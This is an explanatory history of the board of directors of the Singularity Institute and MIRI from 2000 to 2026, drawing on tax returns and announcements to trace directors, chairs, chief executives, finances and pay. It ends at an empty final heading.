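# The board of directors of the Singularity Institute and MIRI, 2000 to 2026

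## What the board does, and the founders' board of 2000 to 2008

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human artificial intelligence. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "Singularity" here means the technological creation of a smarter-than-human mind. The institute adopted its current name in early 2013. Most of its funding comes from donations. Its *Transparency and Financials* page reports 4,488 donors since the founding, ten of whom gave at least $500,000 each.

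A nonprofit has no owners. State law gives its powers to a board of directors, which acts by vote, and individual directors have no authority over the staff. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. It also sets or approves top executives' pay, adopts the budget and is accountable for how the organisation manages its money. If directors with no stake in the matter approve a salary using figures from comparable employers, and record their reasons, the IRS presumes that the salary is reasonable. Where the bylaws say so, the directors also elect their own successors. Such a board can renew itself for decades, and donors and staff have no vote to remove a director. The chair runs the meetings but, unless the bylaws provide otherwise, has one vote like any other director.

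### Reading Form 990

Form 990 is the annual return that a tax-exempt organisation sends to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and anyone may read it. Small organisations can send a shorter form, the 990-EZ. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit returns, gives the current limits for the shorter form as $200,000 in revenue and $500,000 in assets. Both forms list officers, directors, trustees and key employees, paid or unpaid. These lists are the nearest thing to an official register of a board, but they take some care to read.

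The full form lists everyone who held a post at any point in the year. MIRI's return for 2015 lists two executive directors, Luke Muehlhauser, paid $27,083, and Nate Soares, paid $66,250, because Soares took over from Muehlhauser that June. Similarly, a director who resigned in January would appear alongside one who joined in December. Working out when a director joined or left therefore requires comparing the lists from neighbouring years or finding an announcement.

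The table lists officers and well-paid employees as well as directors. ProPublica's version of the 2022 return has eleven names, only five of them with "director" or "chairperson" in their title. Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer and treasurer, appears only as an officer. Since 2008 the full form has had tick-boxes that mark who is a director, but ProPublica's summary leaves them out. Older returns identify directors only by title.

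The redesign of 2008 also brought in a count of independent directors. By the IRS's instructions for the form, a director is independent if three things hold for the year. The organisation did not pay them as an officer or employee. It did not pay them more than $10,000 as an outside contractor, leaving aside expenses and a reasonable fee for board service. And neither they nor their family had dealings with the organisation of the sort that it must report on Schedule L, the part of the return that covers loans, grants and business with insiders. (The same conditions extend to payments and dealings involving related organisations.)

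Large donors pass this test because the IRS expressly exempts donors, whatever the size of their gifts. The test covers money the organisation gives a director, but not money the director gives the organisation, friendship or shared conviction. A board made up entirely of the institute's biggest funders could therefore count as fully independent.

The institute's returns give no official count of independent directors for the founders' years. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a review of the returns by a prospective donor with no tie to the institute, lists the form filed for each year: the short form for 2002 to 2004, the full form for 2005 to 2007, the short form for 2008, and the full form for 2009. The short form has no question about independence, and the full form had none before 2008, so the 2009 return is the first that could include the count.

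The same reviewer found arithmetic errors. The most serious was an opening balance for 2006 that was $70,179 lower than the previous year's figures implied. Later returns had the expected values, so the money was not missing, and the reviewer thought some expenses had probably been entered in one part of the form but not another. A small office filled in these forms, and any single line could be wrong.

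### The founding

Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had known each other for some years from an email list for Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Both believed that within a few decades people could build an AI able to improve its own design. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) had already proposed an institution to pursue this.

Accounts differ on who counts as a founder. Joshua Fox's *The Singularity Wars* (2013) names only Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute at the time, names Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed chronology on a wiki, adds Sabine Atkins, whose surname was then Stoeckel. The longest list is the most believable, because it comes from the most careful of the three accounts and Sabine Atkins was still on the board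 more than seven years later.

Sources disagree on the exact day. The Wikipedia copy gives 22 July 2000 and Timelines gives 27 July. A note that Yudkowsky later added to his plan dates the institute's creation to July 2000 without giving a day. Both dates could be real, since founders can agree to start an organization, sign the papers and file them on different days. The filing stamp on the articles of incorporation would show when the corporation came into being. According to the Wikipedia copy, the institute was founded in Atlanta, Georgia, and was based there until it moved to Silicon Valley in February 2005.

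On 8 April 2001, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced that the institute was now a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so US donors could deduct their gifts. Yudkowsky signed the announcement as Research Fellow.

The first directors oversaw a plan to build an AI. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, another notice of the exemption, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was to design and teach the "seed AI" that would become the first mind beyond the human level. According to Timelines, the purpose on the institute's returns until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The wording was widened in 2007 to include support for other people's research.

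The founders seem to have had no chief executive for more than three years. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still writing to supporters about the need for one. The institute eventually chose Tyler Emerson, who had helped to organise a futurist conference at Stanford. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, dates the announcement to 4 March 2004. According to the Wikipedia copy, he started on 11 March as the second full-time employee.

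In the same bulletin, the institute asked major donors to match gifts of up to $10,000 towards what it called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The bulletin also mentioned an updated web page with information about the board and the staff, so the institute publicly distinguished between the two by the spring of 2004. The bulletin names no directors.

### The board in January 2008

The fullest list of directors from the period is in the Singularity Institute's *Master Document* (2008), an internal planning paper dated 9 January 2008. The five directors listed are Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins, Tyler Emerson, Ray Kurzweil and Michael Raimondi. Yudkowsky is on the staff list as a research fellow, the title he had used in 2001, but is not listed as a director.

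The paper is marked as version 0.1, a work in progress and subject to change, and its sections on mission, goals and guiding principles contain only the placeholder "Text." Whoever later made it public described it as coming from a practically non-existent version of the institute. But the factual parts appear to come from real records. They include a bank balance to the dollar, $568,842, and a budget of $391,000 that matches the sum of its four components to within rounding. Someone who had those figures probably knew who sat on the board.

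Yudkowsky was a founder, so his absence from the board list is surprising. He probably had no seat at that point, though the compiler may have forgotten him. Being listed as staff would not explain his absence, because Emerson is on both lists.

This is consistent with what *SIAI—An Examination* reports from the returns. Between 2002 and 2005 Yudkowsky was paid in research grants, which, according to the returns, included no public funds. The reviewer's explanation is that he was also an officer, and an officer need not be a director. From 2006 the institute reported its key officers' pay, including his, as salary. He may still have been a director in the first years and stepped down before 2008. He was on the board by 2011, after the turnover that followed a theft in 2009, and became its chair much later.

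If the draft is right, Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known founder and main researcher, spent at least part of this period working under a board on which he had no vote. The other two founders, the executive director, Raimondi and a famous futurist had the formal power to hire, pay or dismiss him. This may have mattered little in practice, because the institute existed largely to support his work and it is hard to imagine these directors overruling him on it.

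The joining dates are mostly guesswork:

- Brian and Sabine Atkins were there at the founding and there in January 2008. Unbroken service in between is likely but undocumented.

- Emerson presumably joined the board at some point after his appointment in March 2004. He left the institute in early 2009.

- Kurzweil, the inventor and author of *The Singularity Is Near*, came in as an adviser in late 2004 and had become a director by January 2008. *The Singularity Wars* has him serving on the board "in varying capacities" in the years up to 2010, a phrase loose enough to cover his time as an adviser too. In a comment under Fox's post, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's chief executive, doubted that Kurzweil had been a director for very long. Muehlhauser had arrived only in 2011, so he was not speaking from memory of the period. A short directorship after a longer spell as adviser would fit everything.

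- Raimondi's seat rests on the draft alone, with no date of arrival or departure.

The draft also names no chair. It gives a title to each of the nine people on the staff list but to none of the directors. Emerson (2008) signs *February 2008 Update*, a newsletter sent seven weeks later, as executive director and mentions no chair. The five-member board may well have had one anyway, since many bylaws require it. Brian Atkins would be the natural guess, but it is only a guess.

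The best way to check the draft is to compare it with the institute's tax returns for 2007 and 2008. Both are public, but ProPublica has extracted no names from the institute's returns for years before 2014, so the names have to be read from the scans. Anyone listed on both returns was very probably in post when the draft was written. Someone listed only on the 2007 return had probably left by then, and their presence in the draft would count against it. If both returns list Yudkowsky as a director, the draft is wrong about him. Without that check, the draft is good evidence that the Atkinses, Emerson and Kurzweil held seats, since other sources tie each of them to the institute's leadership. It is weaker evidence that Raimondi held a seat and that Yudkowsky did not.

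### Directors and advisers

The institute's own wording makes the board look bigger than it was. The draft's staff list includes six people whose titles begin "Director of", such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Director of Research, but none of them was on the board. The "Leadership News" section of Emerson's newsletter groups Kurzweil, a director, with two staff members, Goertzel and Yudkowsky, and with the investor Peter Thiel, who was neither a director nor on staff.

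The institute announced an advisory board on 14 October 2004 with two members, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group. Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, joined before the end of that year. By January 2008 Kurzweil had become a director and the Singularity Institute had eight advisers: Bostrom, Peterson, de Grey, Thiel, Peter Cheeseman of NASA, Neil Jacobstein, Stephen Omohundro and Barney Pell. An advisory board has no legal standing, and its members lend their names and give advice but cannot vote on the budget or the chief executive. Bostrom's listing on the website is some evidence of the institute's reputation in those years, but it doesn't show who governed the institute.

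The distinction matters most for donors. Thiel became an adviser on 13 February 2006, in the last week of a fundraiser in which he matched gifts up to $100,000. In 2007, according to *SIAI—An Examination*, he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Their gifts totalled $323,000, and planned spending for the following year was $391,000. None of the three is among the directors in the January 2008 draft. They had no votes, but they had considerable influence because they could stop giving and the organisation had little more than a year's money in the bank. Major donors gained votes in the turnover after the theft.

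## The new board after the 2009 theft, and Edwin Evans as chair to 2022

In November 2009 the Singularity Institute discovered a theft. It reported a loss of $118,803 on its return for that year and attributed it to "misappropriation of assets, by a contractor", as quoted by Timelines. Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, later told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794. The theft came to nearly a fifth of that amount.

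The institute had to disclose the loss because, since 2008, the full Form 990 has required organisations to report whether they learned of a "significant diversion" of their assets during the year. The IRS counts a diversion as significant if it exceeds the lowest of $250,000, 5% of receipts or 5% of assets, which for the institute was about $31,600 at most. Such losses were not rare. KQED's *Local nonprofits on list of organizations hit by theft fraud* reports that a Washington Post investigation found nearly 50 cases in the broadcaster's area, including ones at San Francisco Ballet and the Tides Foundation.

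Accounts differ on who took the money. The return mentions one contractor, but Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's chief executive, wrote in his July 2012 *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that two former employees had stolen it. He added that the institute had won court judgments that year requiring both to repay it all, and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. The full return for 2014, available through ProPublica, records another $14,316 as "recovered loss from settlement". On those figures, the institute had recovered less than a fifth of the money by the end of 2014, though the returns for 2012 and 2013 may show further recoveries.

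Willey, an intern, discovered the theft before the directors did, which doesn't reflect well on the board of the time. According to Timelines, which relies here on her own recollection, she joined in September 2009 and found the theft two months later. The institute made her chief compliance officer that December and chief operating officer the following April.

The fullest description of what the board did next is a 2011 reader comment on *SIAI—An Examination*, the outside review of the institute's returns. The commenter did not know every detail of the new controls, but was sure that directors could now view the bank accounts online at any time and that they reviewed the transactions at monthly board meetings. Those meetings had begun in February 2010. The commenter also wrote that the board had undergone major turnover and now consisted of "three major recent donors" plus Yudkowsky and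 Michael Vassar, the institute's president.

### The donor majority

The comment does not name the three donors, but they were most likely Edwin Evans, Matthew Fallshaw and Kevin Fischer. The tax return for 2014, the earliest for which ProPublica gives names, lists them as unpaid directors alongside Vassar and Yudkowsky. The five seats were still divided the same way three years later, and the simplest explanation is that the same people held them throughout.

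The guess about Evans is the safest of the three, because he was certainly a major donor at the time. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, he and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, matched gifts to the institute up to a total of $125,000. The guesses about Fallshaw and Fischer are based only on the pattern of seats. The returns for 2010 and 2011 should name all three donors, but they are available only as scans.

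The departures of the founders' directors are no better documented. Ray Kurzweil, Brian and Sabine Atkins and Michael Raimondi had all left by the time of the 2011 comment, unless one of them counted as a "recent" major donor, which is unlikely. Kurzweil's involvement seems to have ended around 2010.

The only evidence that the theft caused the old directors to leave is that the two events happened close together, and some of the change came earlier. Tyler Emerson, the previous chief executive and a director, left in early 2009, and Vassar introduced himself as president on 16 February, nine months before anyone discovered the theft. The old directors may already have been gradually leaving.

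Giving donors the majority was probably a good response to the theft. They had recently given a lot of money, so they had reason to check where it went, and as directors they had the access and a monthly opportunity to do so. The three donors were also the only directors who could set salaries without a personal stake, because the other two, Vassar and Yudkowsky, were on the payroll. According to Karnofsky's notes from February 2011, Vassar earned about $60,000 a year and Yudkowsky about $80,000.

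Donors were also a practical choice for the board, because they already cared enough to do an unpaid job with some risk of embarrassment. The institute was small and had little standing outside its own circle, so it would have struggled to recruit experienced outsiders.

The main argument against having major donors as directors is that people become major donors to an organisation like this because its case has persuaded them, and usually because they admire the people making it. Such a director may be good at spotting a strange bank transfer but poorly placed to judge whether the research plan makes sense. The form's independence test does not detect this problem because it does not cover gifts or shared conviction.

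A donor's money can also distort the board's discussions. A chief executive who hopes for another large gift will find it hard to tell the donor that they are wrong, and other directors may hesitate to outvote them. If the donor proves to be a poor director, asking them to leave could cost the organisation a good part of its budget. This was a real danger in 2011, when the institute was spending under $1 million a year. But the largest donor apparently had no seat, though smaller donors did. Peter Thiel, an investor who had been an adviser since 2006, gave $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the institute had raised over the previous year, according to the estimate in Karnofsky's notes.

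The new directors tightened control of the bank accounts, but Muehlhauser later admitted that in September 2011 the institute still had no strategic plan or working donor database and had been ignoring its accountant's recommendations. The board had been meeting monthly for a year and a half by then. The donors seem to have dealt first with the weakness that had lost the institute money.

### GiveWell's criticism

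GiveWell looked at the institute twice in these years and criticised the staff and their plans more than the board. In February 2011 Karnofsky spoke mainly to Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme. The notes of the conversation never mention the board, even though the theft had happened little more than a year earlier. Karnofsky doubted whether the institute had the right team. He saw few impressive achievements, and thought that aiming for some would make the staff accountable to something besides their own intuitions.

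Holding staff to account is a board's job, so this was indirectly a criticism of the directors. The institute's representatives replied that they were trying to publish in academic journals and gain more prestigious affiliations. They did not suggest that the board might provide the outside check, perhaps simply because Murray was not a director.

Karnofsky went further in May 2012. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. Muehlhauser largely accepted the criticism of the institute's past competence but disputed some of the arguments about AI. He pointed to a strategic plan that the board had approved, expense records that he shared with the directors, and bank accounts that three or four people now checked regularly. Karnofsky called the response "a significant mark in SI's favor" because it recognised the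 problems. He did not ask for different directors, and the exchange did not change the donor majority on the board.

### The chief executives

This board chose a chief executive twice, which is the most important decision most boards make. It did not choose Vassar, who already held the job when the board formed.

The first was a gamble, because Muehlhauser had never managed an organisation and had a low opinion of this one. He arrived as an intern in April 2011, became a research fellow in September and was executive director by November. Timelines quotes him as saying that, as an intern, he had felt uncomfortable about asking people to donate because what he saw from the inside "wasn't pretty".

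Timelines credits Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors. The finances also suggest improvement. Net assets rose from $430,443 at the end of 2011 to $1,778,189 at the end of 2013, according to ProPublica. That is weaker evidence than it first appears, because about $698,000, roughly half of the combined surplus for those two years, came from asset sales. The institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University in December 2012, which probably accounts for some of that amount.

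Vassar left the staff in 2012 to found MetaMed, a company selling personalised medical research, but he was still a director in 2014. For about two years, he therefore helped supervise his successor as chief executive. That can be awkward for the successor, though there is no sign of trouble here.

Muehlhauser had no vote, at least in 2014. The full return for that year, hosted by ProPublica, lists five voting directors, four of them independent. Yudkowsky drew a salary and so could not be independent. If Muehlhauser, who was also paid, had held a seat, at most three of the five could have been independent. Five other people also have titles that mark them as a director or chairman of the board, which accounts for all five seats. It is unclear whether Muehlhauser had a vote from 2011 to 2013, but nothing suggests that he held a seat and later gave it up.

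Muehlhauser was in an odd position, because he managed Yudkowsky, his best-known member of staff, who was also one of the five people who could dismiss him. Yudkowsky was also paid more. In 2014 MIRI paid him $103,120 and Muehlhauser $67,000, and Yudkowsky continued to earn more than the chief executive every year to 2022.

Muehlhauser announced his departure on 6 May 2015 and named Nate Soares as his successor. Soares, a former Google engineer, had joined MIRI as a researcher the year before. He was a much safer choice because he already worked on the technical research that MIRI had made its main activity in 2013. He remained chief executive for the rest of Evans's time as chair.

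### Evans and the later directors

Evans co-founded Linc Global, which makes customer-service software for retailers. He was chair by 2014, and all nine returns from 2014 to 2022 list him as unpaid chairman or chairperson. He may well have joined the board in 2010 or 2011 as one of the three donors. The date he became chair is less certain because the board's leader is not named in the 2011 comment.

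Evans is also on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's published list of donors who have given at least $500,000, where he is currently eleventh of twelve. The list has no stated order, but it looks like a ranking by size. Between its last two versions, Tallinn moved up three places relative to the other donors already on it, and a new donor in 2026 was added at number four. If the list is ranked by size, Evans's total is probably nearer to $500,000 than to the millions that some others have given. None of the other named individuals on the list appears as a director in any return from 2014 to 2022.

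| Years | Chair | Other directors | Chief executive | Net assets at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Unknown | In turnover; names and dates unconfirmed | Vassar (from February 2009) | $0.44 million |
| 2011 | Unknown | Vassar, Yudkowsky and three donors, probably Evans, Fallshaw and Fischer | Vassar, then Muehlhauser from November | $0.43 million |
| 2012–2013 | Probably Evans | Probably Fallshaw, Fischer, Vassar, Yudkowsky | Muehlhauser | $1.78 million |
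| 2014 | Evans | Fallshaw, Fischer, Vassar, Yudkowsky | Muehlhauser | $2.19 million |
| 2015–2017 | Evans | Fallshaw, Salamon, Yudkowsky; possibly Soares | Muehlhauser, then Soares from June 2015 | $7.65 million |
| 2018–2020 | Evans | Borgeson, Salamon, Yudkowsky; possibly Soares | Soares | $9.56 million |
| 2021–2022 | Evans | Borgeson, Salamon, Soares, Yudkowsky | Soares | $23.76 million |

The main uncertainty in the table is when Soares joined the board. ProPublica's lists give his title from 2015 to 2020 as "Executive Director", a staff title that Muehlhauser also held when he was not on the board. It changes to "Director/President" only in 2021. Soares may have joined the board that year, or he may have been on it all along but listed by his staff title.

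Soares was probably a director from 2015 or soon after. Neither Fischer nor Vassar appears on the return for 2015, and Anna Salamon is the only new name listed simply as "Director". If Soares took the other vacant seat, the board stayed at five; otherwise it shrank to four for six years and could have tied on any vote. The tick-boxes on the full returns could confirm whether he was a director.

The same lists also leave it unclear exactly when Fischer and Vassar left. The 2014 return counts five voting directors, which should be the number at the end of the year. The 2015 return should list anyone who served for even part of that year, but it doesn't list either man. Either both left right at the turn of the year or whoever prepared the 2015 return omitted them by mistake.

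Salamon was already on the institute's staff. As a research fellow, she gave an invited talk on long-term AI forecasting at the Santa Fe Institute in 2009, and two more at that year's Singularity Summit. According to Karnofsky's notes, in early 2011 she had a salary of $36,000 and was working with her colleague Carl Shulman to get the institute's ideas into academic journals. She then co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of the institute and runs workshops on reasoning.

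MIRI and CFAR remained close. CFAR's *Form 990* for 2013 shows its net assets falling from $87,524 to $3,727, and MIRI gave it $20,000 the following year. In 2015, the year Salamon first appears as a MIRI director, CFAR ran a summer programme that helped MIRI recruit researchers. MIRI did not pay her as a director, and she may have counted as independent on its form. But she had spent years on MIRI's staff and now helped to run CFAR, which had a direct interest in MIRI's decisions.

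Blake Borgeson replaced Fallshaw in 2018. He co-founded Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which uses machine learning and images of cells to search for new drugs. Of the directors in this period, he had the public career most clearly separate from MIRI and its community. The board's balance did not change much, since Fallshaw was also an entrepreneur with no staff role. Fallshaw's company, Trike Apps, had hosted LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started.

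The larger change had come in 2015, when the number of unpaid directors who had never, as far as is known, worked for the institute fell from three to two. These two were Evans and Fallshaw, and later Evans and Borgeson. The other seats belonged to Yudkowsky, Salamon and, by 2021 at the latest, Soares. The donors' majority, if Fallshaw and Fischer were donors, lasted about four years before members of the institute's research staff equaled or outnumbered them. Evans still chaired the meetings, but he could no longer win a vote with only the support of other outsiders.

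According to its 2014 tax return on ProPublica, MIRI had no members or other parties with power to elect directors or approve the board's decisions.

### The money the board oversaw

At the end of 2010 the institute had net assets of $439,831, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. At the end of 2021 MIRI had $29,612,703, enough for more than four years. These figures are from ProPublica. Over this period the board's job changed from keeping a small charity solvent and protecting it from theft to deciding how fast to spend nearly $30 million, and on what.

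Most of the growth came in 2017, when contributions rose to $5.8 million from $2.3 million the year before and net assets more than doubled, and in 2021, when contributions reached $25.8 million. After the first increase, the board let annual spending rise from $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020. Much of the new money came from people who had profited from cryptocurrency. An anonymous investor in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, gave in 2018 and 2021 and is first on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of large donors. Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, is third.

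Gifts on that scale weakened the old argument over donors as directors. The $125,000 that Evans and Tallinn offered in the winter of 2010 equaled almost a fifth of the institute's spending for the year, but in 2021 it would have covered about a week. By then MIRI could have managed without Evans's donations, and his influence rested on his vote and his years of experience.

Financial checks improved over the same period. The institute published an outside accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015, and a full audit for each year from 2016. In a review, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that seem wrong, while an auditor tests the records against evidence such as bank statements. The directors may deserve only part of the credit for the change, because California requires an audit of most charities with revenue of $2 million or more, and MIRI's revenue first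 passed that amount in 2016.

According to MIRI's 2014 tax return, the board followed all the steps that lead the IRS to presume a salary reasonable. Under that procedure, Yudkowsky's pay rose from $103,120 in 2014 to $188,233 in 2022, and Soares's rose from $70,000 in 2016, his first full year in charge, to $166,575 in 2022. MIRI spent $3.4 million more than it took in during 2022 but still had $23.8 million at the end of the year. The return for that year was the last to list Evans as chair before Yudkowsky replaced him.

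## Yudkowsky as chair: the 2023 reorganisation and the board since

Yudkowsky replaced Evans as chair in 2023, during a wider reorganisation of MIRI's leadership. Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, made the changes public that October in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*, months after some of them had happened. MIRI was by then putting most of its effort into warning the public about AI, and Duleba wrote that technical research was "no longer our top priority".

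### The new posts

Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, became chief executive. MIRI tried out the arrangement from February 2023 and made it official in June. Bourgon had been at MIRI longer than anyone except Yudkowsky and already handled much of the day-to-day management, while Soares concentrated on strategy and research. Soares described the handover as largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", though it did give Bourgon more authority. He also wrote that morale had been low, that he had seen few hopeful paths in recent years, and that Bourgon was better placed to use the political openings created by growing public awareness of AI.

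Bourgon did not gain a seat on the board. According to a footnote to the announcement, many US nonprofits call their chief executive the "executive director", but MIRI gave Bourgon the title "CEO" because it prefers to keep "director" for board members.

The same footnote describes Soares as a member of the board during his time as chief executive. This makes it more likely that he became a director in 2015 or soon after, and that the board had five members through those years. But the wording would also loosely fit someone who joined halfway through, and MIRI had not always kept to its rule about titles, since Muehlhauser was executive director in 2014 without a seat on the board.

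Soares became president and stayed on the board. MIRI called the presidency a new role, though its tax returns for 2021 and 2022 had already listed him as "Director/President". He may have held the title in those years only as a formal corporate office.

Yudkowsky became chair and Evans stayed on as an ordinary director. The stated reason was to "better reflect the de facto reality" that Yudkowsky's views carry a lot of weight in MIRI's strategy. The announcement gives no date for the change, but the 2022 return still lists Evans as chair, so it probably happened between January and October 2023.

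Blake Borgeson replaced Yudkowsky as the board's secretary, a post Yudkowsky had held since at least 2014. Jimmy Rintjema, the new chief financial officer, replaced Bourgon as treasurer, and Alex Vermeer became chief operating officer. Neither Rintjema nor Vermeer is a director. The table lists the posts and reported pay, before benefits, of the directors and the chief executive. The pay figures are from ProPublica.

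| Person | Post in 2022 | Post after the change | Board vote | Pay 2022 | Pay 2023 | Pay 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Director, secretary | Chair, head researcher | Yes | $188,233 | $573,477 | $599,970 |
| Soares | Director, chief executive | Director, president | Yes | $166,575 | $206,615 | $236,614 |
| Bourgon | Chief operating officer, treasurer | Chief executive | No | $146,510 | $149,883 | $241,531 |
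| Evans | Chair | Director | Yes | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Borgeson | Director | Director, secretary | Yes | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Salamon | Director | Director | Yes | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The same five people had votes before and after the reorganisation, so on paper Yudkowsky gained only the powers that come with running the meetings and any others that MIRI's policies give the chair.

### Separate research budgets

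Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising. To balance their views, according to MIRI, the board gave each of them a budget for technical research of his choice, in addition to the research the organisation funded as a whole.

Separate budgets let the board avoid choosing a single research programme. If the directors had voted on one, Yudkowsky and Soares would each have had a vote and Bourgon would have had none. Instead, each of the three could fund work that the other two thought hopeless, which is reasonable when nobody knows what will work. But it is harder to hold anyone to account for a project that only one person had to approve, particularly when that person is also a director. MIRI did not announce the size of the budgets or how the board would review the spending.

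It is unclear whether the budgets still exist. The announcement described them as the current arrangement, but MIRI's priorities have since moved further from technical research. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* ranked policy and communications above research. *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter* reported that MIRI had parted ways with its researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason. Research spending fell from $5.1 million in 2023 to $3.2 million in 2024, according to MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2024, and much of the 2024 total went to research on AI governance. Grants to others fell from $318,000 to $119,058. Some of that money may have come from the three leaders' budgets, but the accounts do not list them separately.

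In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee, giving a personal view, said that MIRI staff ask whether a project is worth doing and then look for the resources, and seldom have a fixed amount of money to divide. The employee didn't mention separate budgets for the leaders. This is weak evidence that those budgets have ended, since the question was about projects in general. Most likely they have either ended or become a small part of what MIRI does.

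### Yudkowsky's pay

Yudkowsky's reported pay tripled in the year he became chair. The returns for 2023 and 2024 list his title as "Chair, Head Researcher" and do not divide his pay between the two jobs. In its 2024 return, MIRI left blank the space for explanations in Schedule J, the part of the form that details high earners' pay. Nothing in the filings suggests that he receives a fee for chairing the board, and neither the filings nor the announcement explains the increase.

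His 2024 pay was about two and a half times Bourgon's and 9% of MIRI's total spending. It slightly exceeded the $595,907 MIRI received in contributions that year, though MIRI was then funding itself mainly from earlier years' gifts. In 2021, according to ProPublica, MIRI paid a similar salary, $599,902, to Edward Kmett, an employee who was not on the board.

Critics online have argued that such a salary gives Yudkowsky a financial reason to keep warning about AI, or at least makes him easier to attack. Others have replied that experienced researchers at AI companies earn as much or more. Some people believed that a donor had funded the salary so that he could afford to change his mind. In *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum posts, Yudkowsky says that he did receive a one-time gift of cryptocurrency partly for that purpose, but not through MIRI. The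 gift therefore doesn't account for the salary in the returns.

Under MIRI's *Compensation Policy*, the board should set the pay of the chief executive, other officers and key employees by following the steps that lead the IRS to presume a salary is reasonable. The policy defines a key employee as someone who earns over $150,000, has influence over the whole organisation comparable to a director's, and is among its 20 best-paid employees. Yudkowsky is no longer secretary, but he meets this definition.

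MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, its full Form 990, describes a process that matches the policy. According to Schedule O, where organisations explain their answers, directors looked at industry salary data and reached a consensus through discussion and voting, and those with conflicts declared them and stood aside.

Soares ought to have stood aside for the decision on Yudkowsky's pay as well as his own, because each could otherwise favour the other. If he did, the three unpaid directors set Yudkowsky's pay. Schedule O doesn't record who stood aside for which decision or name the employers used in the pay comparison. The second omission matters more, because a salary of $600,000 would be extraordinary at a small research charity but fairly ordinary for a senior researcher at a leading AI company. The result therefore depends heavily on which of them the directors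 thought comparable.

### A chair on the staff

A common rule in nonprofit governance is that the chief executive should not chair the board, which exists partly to supervise the chief executive. MIRI has kept the two jobs apart, but Yudkowsky works full time in an organisation that Bourgon runs and chairs the board that can dismiss Bourgon. A chief executive in that position may find it hard to tell the chair that his project is not worth the money.

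Some guidance goes further than recommending the separation of those two jobs. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which evaluates US charities, has long held that no paid director should serve as chair or treasurer, and that a board of MIRI's size should have at most one paid voting member. MIRI meets neither standard, though both are voluntary. It already had two paid directors when Evans was chair, and the change in 2023 was that one of them became chair.

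MIRI's reason for making Yudkowsky chair has some merit. He had far more influence over the institute than an ordinary director, whatever his title. In the same forum comment, he wrote that he had sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice, first in 2001, when he realised that making AI safe might need separate work, and again in the early 2020s, when he concluded that technical research would not succeed in time. With an outsider as chair, a donor might reasonably have thought that someone else set its direction. The new title corrected that impression without giving Yudkowsky a second vote.

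This is a better argument for being open about his influence than for making him chair. MIRI could have described his role on its website and left Evans as chair. An outside chair is more useful when one person already dominates an organisation's thinking, because someone else then decides what the board discusses and can raise awkward subjects, including that person's work and pay.

Two of MIRI's written policies give the chair other duties. Under the *Conflict of Interest Policy*, directors disclose their conflicts to the chair, who brings them to the board. A chair with a conflict discloses it to the vice-chair, but MIRI's returns and staff page list no vice-chair. Under the *Equal Employment Opportunity and Harassment Policies*, an employee who reports a violation and gets no satisfactory response within ten days should contact the chair. Evans was not on the payroll while chair, but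 Yudkowsky is, so employees following the policy would now go to a senior colleague, even if the complaint is about him.

Both policies still refer to an executive director, a title that MIRI has dropped, and the first still has unfilled brackets from a template. MIRI's practice may be better than the text, and its whistleblower policy may offer another route for complaints. Still, MIRI could easily close the gap by making one of the unpaid directors vice-chair and sending complaints about the chair to that person.

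The main safeguard is that the unpaid directors have a majority. MIRI reported five voting directors at the end of 2024, three of them independent. Yudkowsky and Soares draw salaries, so the independent directors must be Borgeson, Evans and Salamon. Together they could reject a budget, replace the chair or dismiss the chief executive, unless the bylaws require more than a simple majority.

The three unpaid directors can outvote Yudkowsky and Soares, the two paid directors, only if all three agree. They each work an average of one hour a week, according to the return, so they depend on the staff for most of what they know about MIRI. No committee has power to act for the board, so they have no pay or audit committee on which to decide things without the paid directors. All three had served with Yudkowsky for about five years or more when he became chair, which may make them reluctant to overrule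 him.

There is no public sign that the other directors have ever outvoted Yudkowsky, but MIRI doesn't publish minutes, so a lost vote could easily have gone unnoticed. The change of chair has probably made little difference in ordinary years. It would matter most in a dispute about Yudkowsky himself, when the staff and the other directors would need someone else to take charge.

Readers who responded to the announcement online paid little attention to any of this and asked mainly about morale, the turn towards public communications and whether MIRI would work on policy.

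### The board by late 2026

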